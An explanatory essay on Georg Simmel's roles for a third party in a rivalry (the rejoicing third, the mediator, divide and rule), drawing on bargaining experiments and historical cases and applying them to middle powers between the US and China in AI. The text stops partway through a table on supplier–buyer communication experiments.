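# The rejoicing third, the mediator and divide-and-rule in three-party rivalry

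## Three parties, two of them rivals

When two parties are rivals, a third party that deals with both can profit from their quarrel, help to settle it, or stir it up. Sociologists have studied these possibilities in families, workplaces, markets and parliaments, and scholars of international relations have studied them among states. Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1908 chapter by the German sociologist Georg Simmel. The practical question is which course serves the third party best, and when.

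That question now also arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China are the two leading powers and rivals. A country or bloc with enough weight could play them off against each other or help them agree on how to limit the technology's dangers. Observers disagree about how much room there is for either. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the split into rival AI blocs as a source of power for the "swing countries" in between. A month later Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, was gloomier, arguing that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built, tested and governed. Both could be right, because a country that two suppliers are courting may get better terms from each and still have no influence over what they sell.

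### Simmel and his text

Simmel (1858–1918) spent most of his career at the University of Berlin without a salaried post. He lectured for fifteen years for student fees only, held an honorary professorship for another fourteen, and became a full professor, at Strasbourg, only at 56. An inheritance from his guardian let him live as a scholar, according to the translator Kurt Wolff's introduction to *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* (1950).

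Simmel was interested in the forms of social life as distinct from its contents. Quarrels over wages, doctrine or a border may all have the same shape, with the same opportunities for a third party. His chapter on groups of three can therefore move within a few pages from marriage to English shipyards to the Roman church, and it makes sense to try its ideas on governments. This approach is also a weakness, because Simmel argued from examples he picked himself, without counts or comparisons. Some of his generalizations, such as that women differ from one another less than men do, have aged badly. The chapter is a good source of definitions and hypotheses, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

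In 1902 the American sociologist Albion Small translated a shorter draft of the argument into English as *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*. Simmel introduced the draft as a chapter of a forthcoming "Sociology", and it already contains all three of his roles for the third party. He published the finished book, *Soziologie*, in 1908. Nicholas Spykman, later known as a theorist of geopolitics, summarized it for Americans in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925), and Wolff's 1950 translation made the full chapter available in English. Wolff broke up Simmel's long sentences and added most of the volume's headings, but the headings that name the three roles are Simmel's own.

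### What changes when two become three

Wolff also supplied the words "dyad" and "triad", which translate German phrases meaning a union of two and an association of three. For studying rivalry, a triad is a set of three parties in which each can affect the relation between the other two. Simmel claims that adding a third member changes a relation of two in kind, whereas adding a fourth or fifth mostly makes the existing group larger.

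Part of Simmel's reasoning was that a pair ends as soon as either member leaves, whereas a group of three can lose a member and still be a group. He wrote of the pair that "for its life, it needs both, but for its death, only one." He thought this affected the relationship even before anyone left. Each member of a pair knows that everything depends on the other, and neither can shift blame or duties onto "the group," because there is no group apart from the two of them.

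A third member, C, also connects A and B indirectly. A and B still deal with each other directly, but C may be able to resolve a disagreement that they cannot. C can also come between them. Simmel's example is a couple's first child. He wrote that estranged couples may not want a child because it would tie them more closely than they wish, while some very devoted couples do not want one because it would stand between them.

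Unlike a pair, a group of three can also have a majority that outvotes one member, and a clever member can use this. According to Simmel, Napoleon found a consulate of three more convenient than a consulate of two because he had to win over only one colleague to dominate both colleagues legally.

Simmel's remarks on servants show how these effects can oppose each other. A single servant tends to grow attached to the employer. Two servants discover what they have in common, including a grievance against the employer. But the employer can also use jealousy between them to keep both obedient, which isn't possible with only one servant.

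Simmel thought a fourth member usually matters much less than a third. He pointed out that a marriage with one child differs greatly from a childless marriage but only modestly from a marriage with two children. Similarly, he said, France's standing in Europe changed at once when it moved close to Russia and would have changed little more with a third or fourth ally. But he allowed that some economic or military advantages appear only when a whole set of alliances is in place, in which case the last partner to join may count as much as the first.

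Some of these arguments are more secure than others. It is a matter of arithmetic that one member of a pair cannot outvote the other. It is nearly as certain that a group of three can survive a departure, although the remaining two may not want to go on together. Whether a third party joins the others or separates them depends entirely on the case. The argument about majorities also needs adjusting for sovereign states, because two of them cannot bind a third by voting. China and the European Union could not outvote the United States, but they could act together against it. Each government therefore has to consider a possible coalition of the other two, which cannot arise when there are only two parties.

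### Three roles and two tests

Simmel derived three typical roles from the triad. Each requires at least three parties, which can be people, groups or states.

- The mediator helps two others reach terms but leaves the decision to them, unlike an arbitrator, to whom the two hand the decision over.
- The rejoicing third (*tertius gaudens*) gains from a conflict or separation between two others that it did not cause.
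- The third party that practices divide and rule (*divide et impera*) deliberately creates, deepens or preserves the division from which it gains.

One way to sort the roles is by whom the third party serves. In Simmel's account, mediators and arbitrators serve the group, which they want to keep from splitting, while the rejoicing third and the divider use the relationship for their own ends. Of these two, only the divider starts the conflict; the rejoicing third takes advantage of an existing one. Spykman drew the same distinction. Simmel had no name for a fourth combination, in which the third party starts a conflict for the good of the pair. A coach may do this by setting two players against each other to improve both, but it hardly arises between hostile states.

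Both tests are harder to apply than they look. A mediator may also gain a fee, some prestige or a quieter neighborhood, so a gain alone doesn't distinguish a mediator from a rejoicing third. It helps to ask what would happen to the gain if the two rivals made up. Simmel observed that the rejoicing third loses its favorable position once the other two unite, whereas a mediator's reward usually depends on the two reaching an agreement.

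The origin of the conflict can be just as unclear, since many third parties find an existing quarrel and then intensify it. Simmel conceded that in practice divide and rule shades into the neighboring types, and Spykman mentioned transitional forms that are difficult to classify. Counting deliberate deepening or prolonging of a conflict as divide and rule, even where the third party did not help start it, removes some of the doubt, but intent can still be hard to establish. A state that sells to both sides of a rivalry may be a rejoicing third or a divider, depending on whether it also works to keep them apart, and outsiders may learn which it was only decades later, if at all.

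### Role and position

A third party's role is what it does, while its position is defined by which parties it has ties with and whether those parties have ties with each other. Simmel saw that a third party can play several roles from the same position. An impartial outsider whom both sides trust to mediate is well placed to exploit them for the same reason, and may also choose to do neither. Network sociologists later made positions measurable with the concept of the structural hole, a gap between two parties who lack a direct tie.

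A third party's position is much easier to observe than its role. For example, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration, the founding text of a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, and also joined China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 members. We can see from this that Kazakhstan stands between the two rivals, but not whether its government eases the rivalry, sharpens it or just profits from it. Being in the middle isn't necessarily an advantage either, and Fortune reported that the country benefits from both American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot."

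The parties can also change roles, so a country is "the third" only in relation to a particular conflict. Simmel noted that in everyday life each of the three mediates in turn, when the other two disagree. The United States is a rival in its contest with China, but would be the third party in a trade dispute between China and the European Union.

### The two AI powers and the possible third poles in December 2026

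The strongest publicly available AI models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to track progress over time. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points. An American model had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

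Other measurements give China a longer lag. The research organization Epoch AI, using its own index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. These figures cover different models, dates and tests, so comparing them with Raschka's does not show that the gap has shrunk from eight months to three. They also compare released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate that Chinese models are some months behind.

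The gap in money is easier to see. Brookings, citing the Stanford AI Index, puts American private AI investment in 2025 at about $286 billion, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion reported for China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding.

Most other states depend on one or both of the two powers. They use American models and cloud services, or they adapt Chinese open-weight models, which cost very little to obtain. In June 2026, a US export-control directive showed what this dependence can mean. It required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Some in China see this dependence as an opportunity. *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports a Chinese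 academic's argument that middle powers will end up relying on American or Chinese technology, and that Beijing should make its own products "indispensable."

A third pole is a state or bloc that at least partly escapes this condition. It has enough AI capability, or enough control of key inputs, that both the United States and China must take its choices into account. Having ties to both is not enough, and a third pole does not have to be neutral.

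The European Union, Japan and South Korea are plausible examples, more for the inputs they supply than for the models they build. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, according to its science ministry, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and Brookings judges that no middle power can match either country across the whole chain from chips to applications. But American AI relies on lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto chips), semiconductor materials and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Either power would find it difficult to ignore a government that could withhold these inputs or decide who gets them first.

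These governments may not have been entirely free to decide. US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington a say over its export. The European Union's members also have to agree before it can act as a pole. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and the Union signed only in late June 2026, after Japan and South Korea. All three candidates now belong to a grouping led by one of the two rivals, so if they try to profit from the rivalry or mediate in it, they do so as members of that grouping.

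## The rejoicing third

Simmel described four ways a rejoicing third can profit from the quarrels of others. In two of them the third party hardly has to do anything, and in the other two it has something that both rivals want.

### Four ways to gain

In the first passive form, two rivals hold each other in check, so the third party can take something that one of them would otherwise have denied it. In the second, one rival does the third party a favor to annoy the other. Simmel's example was English labor law, which he traced in part to the Tories' grudge against liberal manufacturers. The workers got some protection without bargaining for it, although such a benefit may last only as long as the grudge.

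In the active forms, the third party supports one of the rivals, or grants it something, and gets something in return. Simmel distinguished two versions of this. Either two existing enemies each want the third party's help against the other, or two parties become enemies because they want the same favor from it.

If the two sides were enemies before they sought the third party's support, its choice gives one of them an ally and the real fight begins. If they became enemies by competing for that support, its choice usually ends the quarrel, because they have nothing left to compete for. Either way, the third party loses much of what made it worth courting. Simmel noted that a third party can gain simply because it could side with either one, even if the two never come to an open contest.

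The third party can gain much only if it can attach conditions to its choice. Simmel thought that a woman with two suitors usually could not, because her feelings decide the matter and she cannot offer them to whichever suitor promises more. He put the buying public in a competitive market at the other extreme. Customers can ignore any single producer, and producers even try to anticipate their wishes. But customers depend completely on the producers as a group, and if the producers formed a coalition, the positions would reverse at once.

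The third party can benefit from differences between the other two even without open hostility. William the Conqueror ruled Anglo-Saxons and Normans who lived under different laws, and Simmel argued that the king gained judicial power because his subjects had no common body of law to hold against him. The sociologist Ronald Burt later used the term *tertius gaudens* in this wider sense, for people who profit from standing between others who have no contact with each other.

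### Being free to choose

Simmel traced the third party's advantage to its "equal, equally independent, and for this very reason decisive" relation to the two others. The third party may like one rival more than the other, but each rival must believe it could win the third party over, and the third party must be able to turn either down.

In his 1896 article *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel considered a small state that depends completely on two powerful neighbors. When the neighbors quarrel, each demands the small state's full support and blames it for whatever the other forced it to do. But if the small state has even some power of its own and some freedom in using it, the same quarrel can work in its favor. Medieval vassals, for example, could hold land from several lords and swear loyalty to each, which gave them a protection against any one lord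 that unfree men, with only one master, did not have.

In the same article, Simmel mentions that most English workers had until recently seen no need for a party of their own. He thought they had more influence by swinging between the two large parties than they would have had with a separate program. The example was soon outdated when, in 1900, trade unions and socialist societies founded the organization that became the Labour Party. Many organized workers evidently thought that being courted by others was not enough.

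Simmel's main political example in the 1908 chapter was the Center Party, which represented German Catholics. Its principles bound it on only a few questions, so it could vote either way on tariffs, labor laws or military spending, and both sides had a reason to make it an offer. The Social Democrats had no such freedom. Their program obliged them to oppose a tariff on wheat, so its supporters had no reason to approach them and its opponents didn't need to offer anything for their votes.

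This explains why the Center could demand concessions for its support and the Social Democrats could not. How much the Center could demand also depended on how many seats each party held. Simmel thought a very weak third party could still matter, provided the two large ones were nearly balanced. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats and a majority is 51.

| Seats of A, B and C | Which combinations win | What C's five votes can do |
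|---|---|---|
| 48, 47, 5 | Any two parties | Turn either large party into a winner |
| 55, 40, 5 | A alone, or A with anyone | Nothing |

In the first parliament C has about a tenth as many seats as A, but any two parties together have a majority and no party has one alone. C is therefore exactly as pivotal as A or B. In the second parliament C still has five seats but no influence, because A can win without help and B cannot win even with C. A smaller shift would also have ended C's influence, since A needed only three more seats from B in the first parliament to reach 51.

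The example also shows that Simmel's claim needs a qualification. At 48, 47 and 5, C is as strong as the others but no stronger, since A and B can still pass anything together with their 95 votes. If A and B are so hostile that they will never vote together, every majority has to include C, which makes C stronger than either of them. C must also be willing to support either side. If everyone knows that C would never support B, A can count on C's votes and has little reason to offer anything in return.

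Germany's Center Party held 100 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag elected in 1903, and governments often needed its votes. In December 1906 it joined the Social Democrats in refusing money for the colonial war in South West Africa. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow dissolved parliament and fought the election against both parties. The Center won 105 seats, but the conservatives and liberals now had a majority together and agreed to support Bülow without it. The Center lost its influence even though it had gained seats and was still uncommitted on tariffs. It regained that influence in 1909, when the conservatives and liberals split over taxes.

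Simmel published his chapter in 1908, in the middle of this episode. The case supports his view that a third party needs freedom to choose. But that freedom was of little use while the other parties were willing to work together.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Historical cases like this one rarely let us change one condition and hold the rest steady, but experimenters can do so by deciding who may bargain with whom and how much is at stake. According to Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel's *Social Exchange Networks*, many later studies followed a design that Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues developed in 1983. The experimenter randomly assigns people to positions in a network, which they keep throughout. Linked players exchange offers on how to divide a fixed number of points. If they don't agree before time runs out, neither gets anything. In the most common version, each player can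 close only one deal per round.

Cook and her colleagues had five people bargain in a network and told them little about what the others earned, so that ideas about fairness would have less effect. The people on either side of the most central person had more power than that person did, because each of them could also bargain with someone who had poor alternatives.

The simplest test of the rejoicing third is a line of three people, in which the middle player can deal with either end but the two ends cannot deal with each other. Usually 24 points are at stake and the middle player can close only one deal. In theory the middle player should get everything. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare prove this for a seller in the middle and two buyers. One buyer must end up with nothing. If the other buyer keeps any of the gain, the buyer left out could offer the seller slightly more, and both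 that buyer and the seller would be better off. The bargaining can therefore settle only when the seller has the whole gain.

Real players come fairly close to this. Dijkstra (2007) reports in *The Effects of Externalities on Partner Choice and Payoffs in Exchange Networks* that the middle player commonly gets 20 or more of the 24 points. The partner in the deal gets the rest, and the player left out gets nothing.

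Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, explains how competition pushes the price up. Her theory predicts that two bargainers settle where their "resistance" to the deal is equal. For each of them,

resistance = (best possible payoff − agreed payoff) ÷ (agreed payoff − payoff without a deal).

Suppose a buyer values a DVD at $36, the seller has no other use for it, and each must gain at least a dollar. Each can gain at most $35, and gets nothing without a deal. Their resistances are equal at a price of $18, which splits the gain evenly.

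Now suppose a second buyer appears when the seller already has an offer of $18. The seller's payoff without a deal with the second buyer is now $18 instead of zero, so the same formula gives a price of about $24. The first buyer then has to improve on $24, and the next step gives about $27. The bidding can continue until the seller gets $35 and the successful buyer gains $1. The price rises because each new offer means the seller loses less by walking away from the other buyer, not because the seller has become cleverer or tougher.

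The advantage depends on the seller having only one DVD. Emanuelson sorts positions by how many partners a party has, how many deals it can make and how many it needs. Her theory gives three quite different results for a middle party with two possible partners.

| The middle party's situation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| It can make only one deal | It takes nearly the whole gain |
| It can make both deals, and either is worth having alone | It splits each deal evenly |
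| It must make both deals to benefit from either | It is the weaker side in the second deal |

A film director who has to hire two particular actors is in a weak bargaining position. Once the first has signed, the second can ask for more, because the director loses the investment in the first if the second refuses. If the director needs only two of three available actors, the director's position is strong again, because one actor will be left out.

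A country between two rivals gains bargaining power when it has something that only one of them can have, such as an exclusive base or the first place in a queue. If it can sell as much as it likes to each, neither has to fear losing out to the other. The country may do very well from the trade, but its position gives it no extra bargaining power. Good relations with both rivals are therefore not enough to give it leverage, though they are commonly thought to be. A country that needs both rivals, for instance one for components and the other for customers, may be worse off than if it needed only one.

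Larger experiments had similar results. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) placed 36 people at a time in networks where each linked pair had a minute to divide $2. They ran 54 short games, varying the network and the number of deals each player could close. Players with more possible partners tended to have more bargaining power. Being allowed to close more deals tended to reduce a player's power, as the theory predicts.

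The same experiments show that people do not push an advantage as far as the theory allows. More than a third of the deals in Chakraborty and colleagues' games were even splits, and very lopsided ones were rare. The researchers take this as a sign that people dislike inequality. Some of the even splits would have occurred anyway, because several networks gave the bargainers equally good positions. But fairness can hardly explain all the restraint, since players also refused deals that would have left both of them better off. These failures to agree accounted for most of the money the groups left unclaimed.

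Other researchers have found some concern even for the person left out. In *Offers Beyond the Negotiating Dyad*, by Schwaninger, Neuhofer and Kittel, two negotiators could set aside part of the gain for the third member of their network, and on average they gave away ten percent. Kittel and Neuhofer's slides, *Solidarity with Third Players*, describe three-person groups dividing 24 points with one agreement per round, so ten percent would be a little over two points. Kittel, Neuhofer and colleagues (2017) repeated the Austrian experiment in China and Japan and found a very similar pattern. Governments answer to voters and ministries and play for higher stakes, so we can't assume they would be as generous, but the findings do suggest that the theoretical maximum is a poor forecast of what a third party will get.

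Researchers have also concentrated on networks in which the middle party does unusually well. *Exchange Networks*, a survey of all 142,660 possible networks of up to nine members under the one-deal rule, finds this kind of strong power in only 4 percent of them, compared with 43 percent of the 51 networks that earlier studies had examined. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) identifies two features that predict strong power: some members have only one possible partner, and a member's partners are not partners of each other.

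Hostility can supply the second feature. Three parties that can all deal with one another form a triangle, as in the parliament with 48, 47 and 5 seats. No division is stable, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the other two a better deal. If two of them refuse to deal with each other, the triangle becomes a line with the third party in the middle.

### How the advantage ends

Simmel described two ways in which the third party loses its position. In the first, the other two parties unite. He thought this happened to the English monarchy, whose absolute power declined as Normans and Anglo-Saxons merged into one people.

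In a 1984 experiment that Neuhofer and colleagues summarize, Cook and Gillmore gave the two weaker members of a three-person network the chance to form a coalition against the stronger one. They often did, and more readily when the imbalance was greater. The coalition and the stronger member then divided the profits almost equally. A third party that drives a very hard bargain may therefore give the rivals a reason to unite against it.

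The rivals may not need an agreement. Dijkstra ran an experiment with eight groups of three students, in which the middle player had 12 red chips to sell and each of the others could pay in blue chips. In some rounds the two buyers competed as usual, and in others they shared whatever either of them bought and paid. The buyers could not see or talk to each other, so they had no way to form a coalition.

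The middle player received an average of 29.6 blue chips when the buyers competed and 23.4 when they shared the results. The red chips were worth 12 blue ones to the middle player, so the gain fell from about 17.6 to 11.4. The price also rose by about one chip per round under competition, but not under sharing. The theory did less well on the exact price. It predicted at least 36 chips under competition, but only 6 of the 44 deals reached that level, perhaps because six rounds gave the bidding too little time.

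The bidding depended on how each buyer fared when the other got the deal. A buyer who benefits either way has little reason to bid. Dijkstra also worked out the case in which a buyer loses when the other succeeds. The theory predicts fiercer competition there, and preliminary results matched this prediction. Hostile states are usually in this situation, and may pay for an ally or a base mainly to keep the other side from having it. It also means that a third party's price can collapse without the rivals reconciling, if one of them stops minding whether the other wins.

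In Simmel's second ending, the rivals remain divided, but the third party loses what it was exploiting. In English shipyards, trades such as plumbers and blacksmiths, or carpenters and shipbuilders, often fought over which should do a new kind of job. The employer could threaten to give the work to the other trade, and each trade feared that its competitor would do it for less and drag down the standard wage. The proposed solution was for the unions and the employers' federation to fix a wage for each type of work. The employer could then hire whichever trade it preferred.

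The employer could still choose between the two trades, but could no longer use the choice to lower the price. The trades did not have to become friends or settle whose job it was. Such a rule works only if both rivals keep to it, and each has some temptation to undercut the other in secret. It may still be easier to agree on than a general settlement, because it covers only the terms they offer the third party.

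### Egypt between Washington and Moscow

Egypt in the 1950s is a well-known example of a weaker state courted by two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. It had not caused the Cold War, and it dealt with both sides. Between 1955 and 1958 it obtained weapons from the Soviet side, a Western offer to help pay for a dam and, after the West withdrew that offer, a Soviet loan for the dam's first stage.

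In February 1955 an Israeli raid on Gaza killed more than thirty Egyptian soldiers, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser's government pressed harder for modern arms. It asked the United States, which was willing to sell some but wanted payment in dollars that Egypt did not have. Nasser told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union was also offering arms, and some officials suspected he was bluffing. In September he announced a large purchase from Czechoslovakia, which was acting for the Soviet Union and would accept cotton as payment.

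Until then the West had been Egypt's main source of arms and could largely set the terms. The purchase showed that Egypt had an alternative. Less than three months later the United States and Britain offered about $70 million in grants, $56 million of it American, toward the first stage of a high dam at Aswan, which Egypt wanted for irrigation and electricity. The World Bank was to lend another $200 million. Western officials had been studying the dam before the arms deal, but the timing suggests that fear of further Soviet gains made the offer quicker and more generous.

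The dam fitted the experiments better than the arms did, because Egypt could buy weapons from several countries but was looking for one principal sponsor for the dam, which would leave the other side out. Nasser used this leverage to object to the World Bank's wish for a say over Egypt's finances and to negotiate over the conditions for months, while reports of a Soviet offer circulated.

On July 19, 1956, the Egyptian ambassador came to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles prepared to accept the Western terms, but Dulles told him the United States was withdrawing its offer. Britain withdrew the next day, and the World Bank loan, which depended on the grants, lapsed. Soviet statements over the following days were contradictory, and the foreign minister, Dmitri Shepilov, at first said Moscow was not considering paying for the dam, which left Egypt without a bidder for the moment.

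Dulles had several reasons, and historians disagree about how much each mattered. Egypt had committed much of its cotton to pay for arms, which cast doubt on whether it could afford its share of the dam. It had also recognized Communist China in May. Members of Congress from cotton-growing states did not want to help a competitor, supporters of Israel also objected, and American allies complained that a neutral country was doing better than they were. Dulles also seems to have thought that the dam would burden whoever paid for it, and that it might be better to leave it to the Soviet Union.

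Two of these reasons bear directly on the theory. Egypt's dealings with Moscow had at first made it more valuable to Washington, but later made it look less independent, until some Americans saw it much as Simmel's tariff supporters saw the Social Democrats. And if a Soviet-built dam would do the United States no great harm, Washington had less reason to outbid anyone. The two rivals were no longer competing over the dam, though they were as hostile as before.

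A week after the withdrawal, Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal Company and said its revenue would pay for the dam. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn. The United States put financial pressure on Britain, the Soviet Union made threats, and the invaders eventually left. Egypt kept the canal, but the two superpowers were hardly bidding against each other, since both wanted the invasion to end. Competition for Arab opinion probably did make Washington less willing to be seen siding with Britain and France.

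The Soviet Union lent Egypt about $175 million for industry in January 1958. In October it agreed to lend another $100 million for the first stage of the dam, at 2.5 percent interest over twelve years, and another loan followed in 1960 for the second stage. Egypt had to repay this money, whereas the Western offer had included $70 million in grants. But Egypt avoided the World Bank's supervision of its finances.

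Egypt probably got more from both powers than either would have given it without a rival. But it could not make them bid at the same time, and it lost more than two years to the delay. A third party in this position has to judge when an offer is as good as it will get, usually without knowing whether the other bidder is serious.

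## Divide and rule

A party that practices divide and rule works to keep the other two apart. Egypt did not have to do this, because the rivalry between Washington and Moscow already existed. Simmel defined the strategy by its intention, writing in *The Triad* that the third party "intentionally produces the conflict in order to gain a dominating position." Typically the other two begin as allies, or at least need each other against the third party, which turns their strength on each other. They may then hold each other in check, leaving the third party free to pursue its own aims, or wear each other down until neither can resist it.

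Many of his examples are milder than this wording suggests. In these, the third party only prevents an alliance and never produces a conflict, so divide and rule has to include preserving a division as well as creating one.

### From bans to open fighting

Simmel arranged the methods on a scale that starts with preventing alliances nobody has yet proposed. Governments have forbidden political associations, or forbidden lawful associations to join forces, without knowing of any plot. He thought the Anglo-Norman kings similarly scattered the manors of their great vassals, some of whom had seats in seventeen to twenty-one shires, so that no lord could build up a compact territory. Historians now attribute much of this scattering to the piecemeal way the Normans took over English estates, so it may have suited the kings without being a deliberate strategy.

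Preventing parties from uniting has more effect when they already want to unite. Employers in Simmel's day often refused to negotiate with anyone who was not their own employee. This kept out negotiators who had nothing to fear from the employer and stopped workers in different trades from bargaining through one person for a common wage. Some employers' associations made the refusal compulsory for their members, presumably because an employer acting alone might have been tempted to settle.

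The third party can also give the other two a reason to envy each other. According to Simmel, the Incas divided a conquered tribe roughly in half and put a supervisor over each half, one ranking slightly above the other. Supervisors of equal rank might have led a revolt together, and if one had ranked far above the other, the lower one would have followed him. With a small difference in rank, the higher one would insist on leading and the lower one would see no reason to obey. Unequal gifts can have the same effect, but only if the recipients keep them. An attempt to set Aboriginal Australians against one another in this way failed because they shared whatever any of them received.

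Distrust is more useful against large groups, where conspirators must rely on people they hardly know. Venice invited its citizens to denounce one another, so nobody could be sure an acquaintance was not working for the state inquisition. Simmel credited this policy with the near absence of open revolts in the city's later history. Alder and Wang (2014), in *Divide and Rule*, develop a similar idea in an economic model where political elites start ethnic conflicts to destroy trust between groups and so stay in power.

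In the most extreme cases, the two parties fight. Venice wanted the estates of noble families on the mainland, so it gave high titles to their younger or lesser members. This offended the elders and led to brawls, after which the government could legally confiscate the estates of the guilty.

If the third party has to join the fight, Simmel thought it should usually support the stronger of the two rivals until the weaker is beaten, and then turn on the survivor. In his example, a powerful industrialist has two smaller competitors. The industrialist first ruins the smaller one through a price agreement with the larger, and then undersells the larger.

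Helping the stronger rival against the weaker makes sense only for a third party that can beat the survivor. Suppose the third party has a strength of 10 and its rivals have 7 and 5. Together they could defeat it, but neither could do so alone. It can safely help the stronger rival against the weaker, provided the winner does not take over the loser's strength. If the third party had a strength of only 6, this would leave it facing a rival with a strength of 7, so it would do better to support the weaker one.

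### France and the Ottoman Empire

Unlike Simmel, the sociologist Karen Barkey compared rulers who divided their subjects with similar rulers who did not. Her work on seventeenth-century unrest, including the book *Bandits and Bureaucrats* (1994), examines the French and Ottoman states, which both needed money for war and taxed their peasants heavily. French peasants often rebelled, sometimes with local nobles supporting or leading them. Ottoman peasants also suffered badly but did not join with landholders in comparable revolts.

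Barkey traced the difference to the ties between peasants and the people above them. French lords often had long-standing local ties and reasons to protect their peasants from royal tax collectors. The Ottoman government granted cavalrymen the revenue from land, not the land itself, and often moved them after only a few years. The cavalrymen competed with one another for the next grant and had little time to form ties with villagers.

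The government also faced large bandit armies, many made up of former soldiers, and bought off some of their leaders with offices. In 1607 the grand vizier, Murad Pasha, gave the rebel Kalenderoğlu Mehmed a governorship and marched against Canbuladoğlu Ali, a more powerful rebel in northern Syria. He defeated Ali that year and Kalenderoğlu the next. Contrary to Simmel's advice, he bought off the weaker rebel and fought the stronger one first.

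Two cases cannot rule out other explanations. Ottoman peasants could take complaints to a local judge, for example, and the government had ordinary administrative reasons for rotating landholders. But the comparison suggests that a ruler can prevent an alliance by keeping relationships short, without stirring up hostility between the parties.

### The price of staying out

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) treat the maxim as a label for several related ideas, which they sort using game theory. The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Divide and conquer!*, which announced the paper, lists news items that applied the phrase to party politics, car dealerships and decorating small rooms.

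Posner and colleagues analyze games in which cooperation between two players would harm a third party outside the game. The third party can prevent cooperation by sabotaging the players' communication, paying bribes or imposing penalties. It may only want to avoid a loss, whereas Simmel's third party wants power over the other two. This wider definition includes some dividers most people would approve of, such as a competition authority that breaks up a cartel by promising leniency to the first member who confesses.

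To see how a bribe works, suppose A and B are suppliers who could together force their customer, C, to pay them 12 more, which they would share equally. Neither can do it alone, and if one tried, C would punish it by withdrawing business worth 2.

| | B acts | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | A gains 6, B gains 6 | A loses 2, B gets 0 |
| A stays out | A gets 0, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

If A and B each expect the other to act, both will act and C will lose 12. Suppose C offers A 7 to stay out. A accepts because it would gain only 6 by acting with B. B will not act alone, so C saves 5. An offer like this can work if it is more than A's share of the joint gain and less than C's loss.

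C may be able to pay less. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will act, acting is worth (½ × 6) − (½ × 2) = 2 to A, and an offer of 3 is enough. C can pay even less by offering the money to whichever supplier accepts first. If A expects B to accept, A gains nothing by refusing and may as well take 1.

Talking to each other can help A and B in two ways. First, they can assure each other that they will act. Once A is certain of B, an offer of 3 no longer tempts A, and C has to offer more than 6. Second, they can change how they share the gain. If C offers A 7, B can promise A 2 of its own 6, so that A gets 8 and B still gets 4. C can raise its offer, but B can keep responding until A gets all 12, when C would be paying as much as it stood to lose. This bidding makes A a rejoicing third between B and C.

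B's promise helps only if A believes it. C's promise has the same problem, because C has no need to pay once the joint action has collapsed. C can still win the bidding if it would lose more from the joint action than the other two would gain. If C would lose 20 and they would gain only 12 together, C can offer A 13, which B cannot match. A also has to consider what C will do later, since an offer of 7 is worth only 3 if C is likely to take 4 from A once B is out of the way.

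### Who can talk to whom

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) tested a harsher version, in which the bribe comes out of what the leader takes from the victim. A leader could take 6 points from one of two followers. The leader kept 2 of these points, the other follower received 1, and the remaining 3 were lost. The followers could defeat the leader only if both paid a cost to resist. By resisting, the favored follower would pay that cost and, if the leader was defeated, also give up the 1 point. A purely self-interested favored follower would therefore never resist, and in theory it should not matter what the two followers said to each other.

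Leaders divided the followers substantially less often in sessions where the followers could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. The favored follower's message was the important one. Some favored followers were evidently willing to bear a loss to stop the leader, and the victim could learn from the message when resistance had a chance.

Even when the same people met repeatedly, leaders still divided the followers at least half the time if there was no communication, and they retaliated against favored followers who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader exploited the followers for most of the game. In nine of these, only the favored follower resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then made that follower the victim. When the researchers concealed which follower was which, leaders could not retaliate this way,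 and resistance increased.

Leaders also learned to divide the followers. Some began by taking from both at once, but in the first ten rounds the followers defeated 69 percent of these attempts. After that, leaders directed more than 95 percent of their exploitation at a single follower.

In *Communication in Vertical Markets*, Möllers, Normann and Snyder (2016) examined whether it matters that all three parties can hear the conversation. They put 285 people into changing groups of one supplier and two buyers, who resold the supplier's product in the same market. The supplier secretly offered each buyer a quantity for a fixed fee.

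The group could earn the most, 100 points, if the buyers sold only two units between them, because selling more lowered the price. But after selling one buyer a unit for a high fee, a supplier could profit by secretly selling extra units to the other buyer. A buyer who feared this had good reason to reject a high fee.

| Who could talk before the offers | Supplier's average profit | Buyers' average joint profit |
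|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.3 | 23.0 |
| The supplier with each buyer privately | 51.1 | 31.4 |
| All three together | 42.5 | 47.1 |

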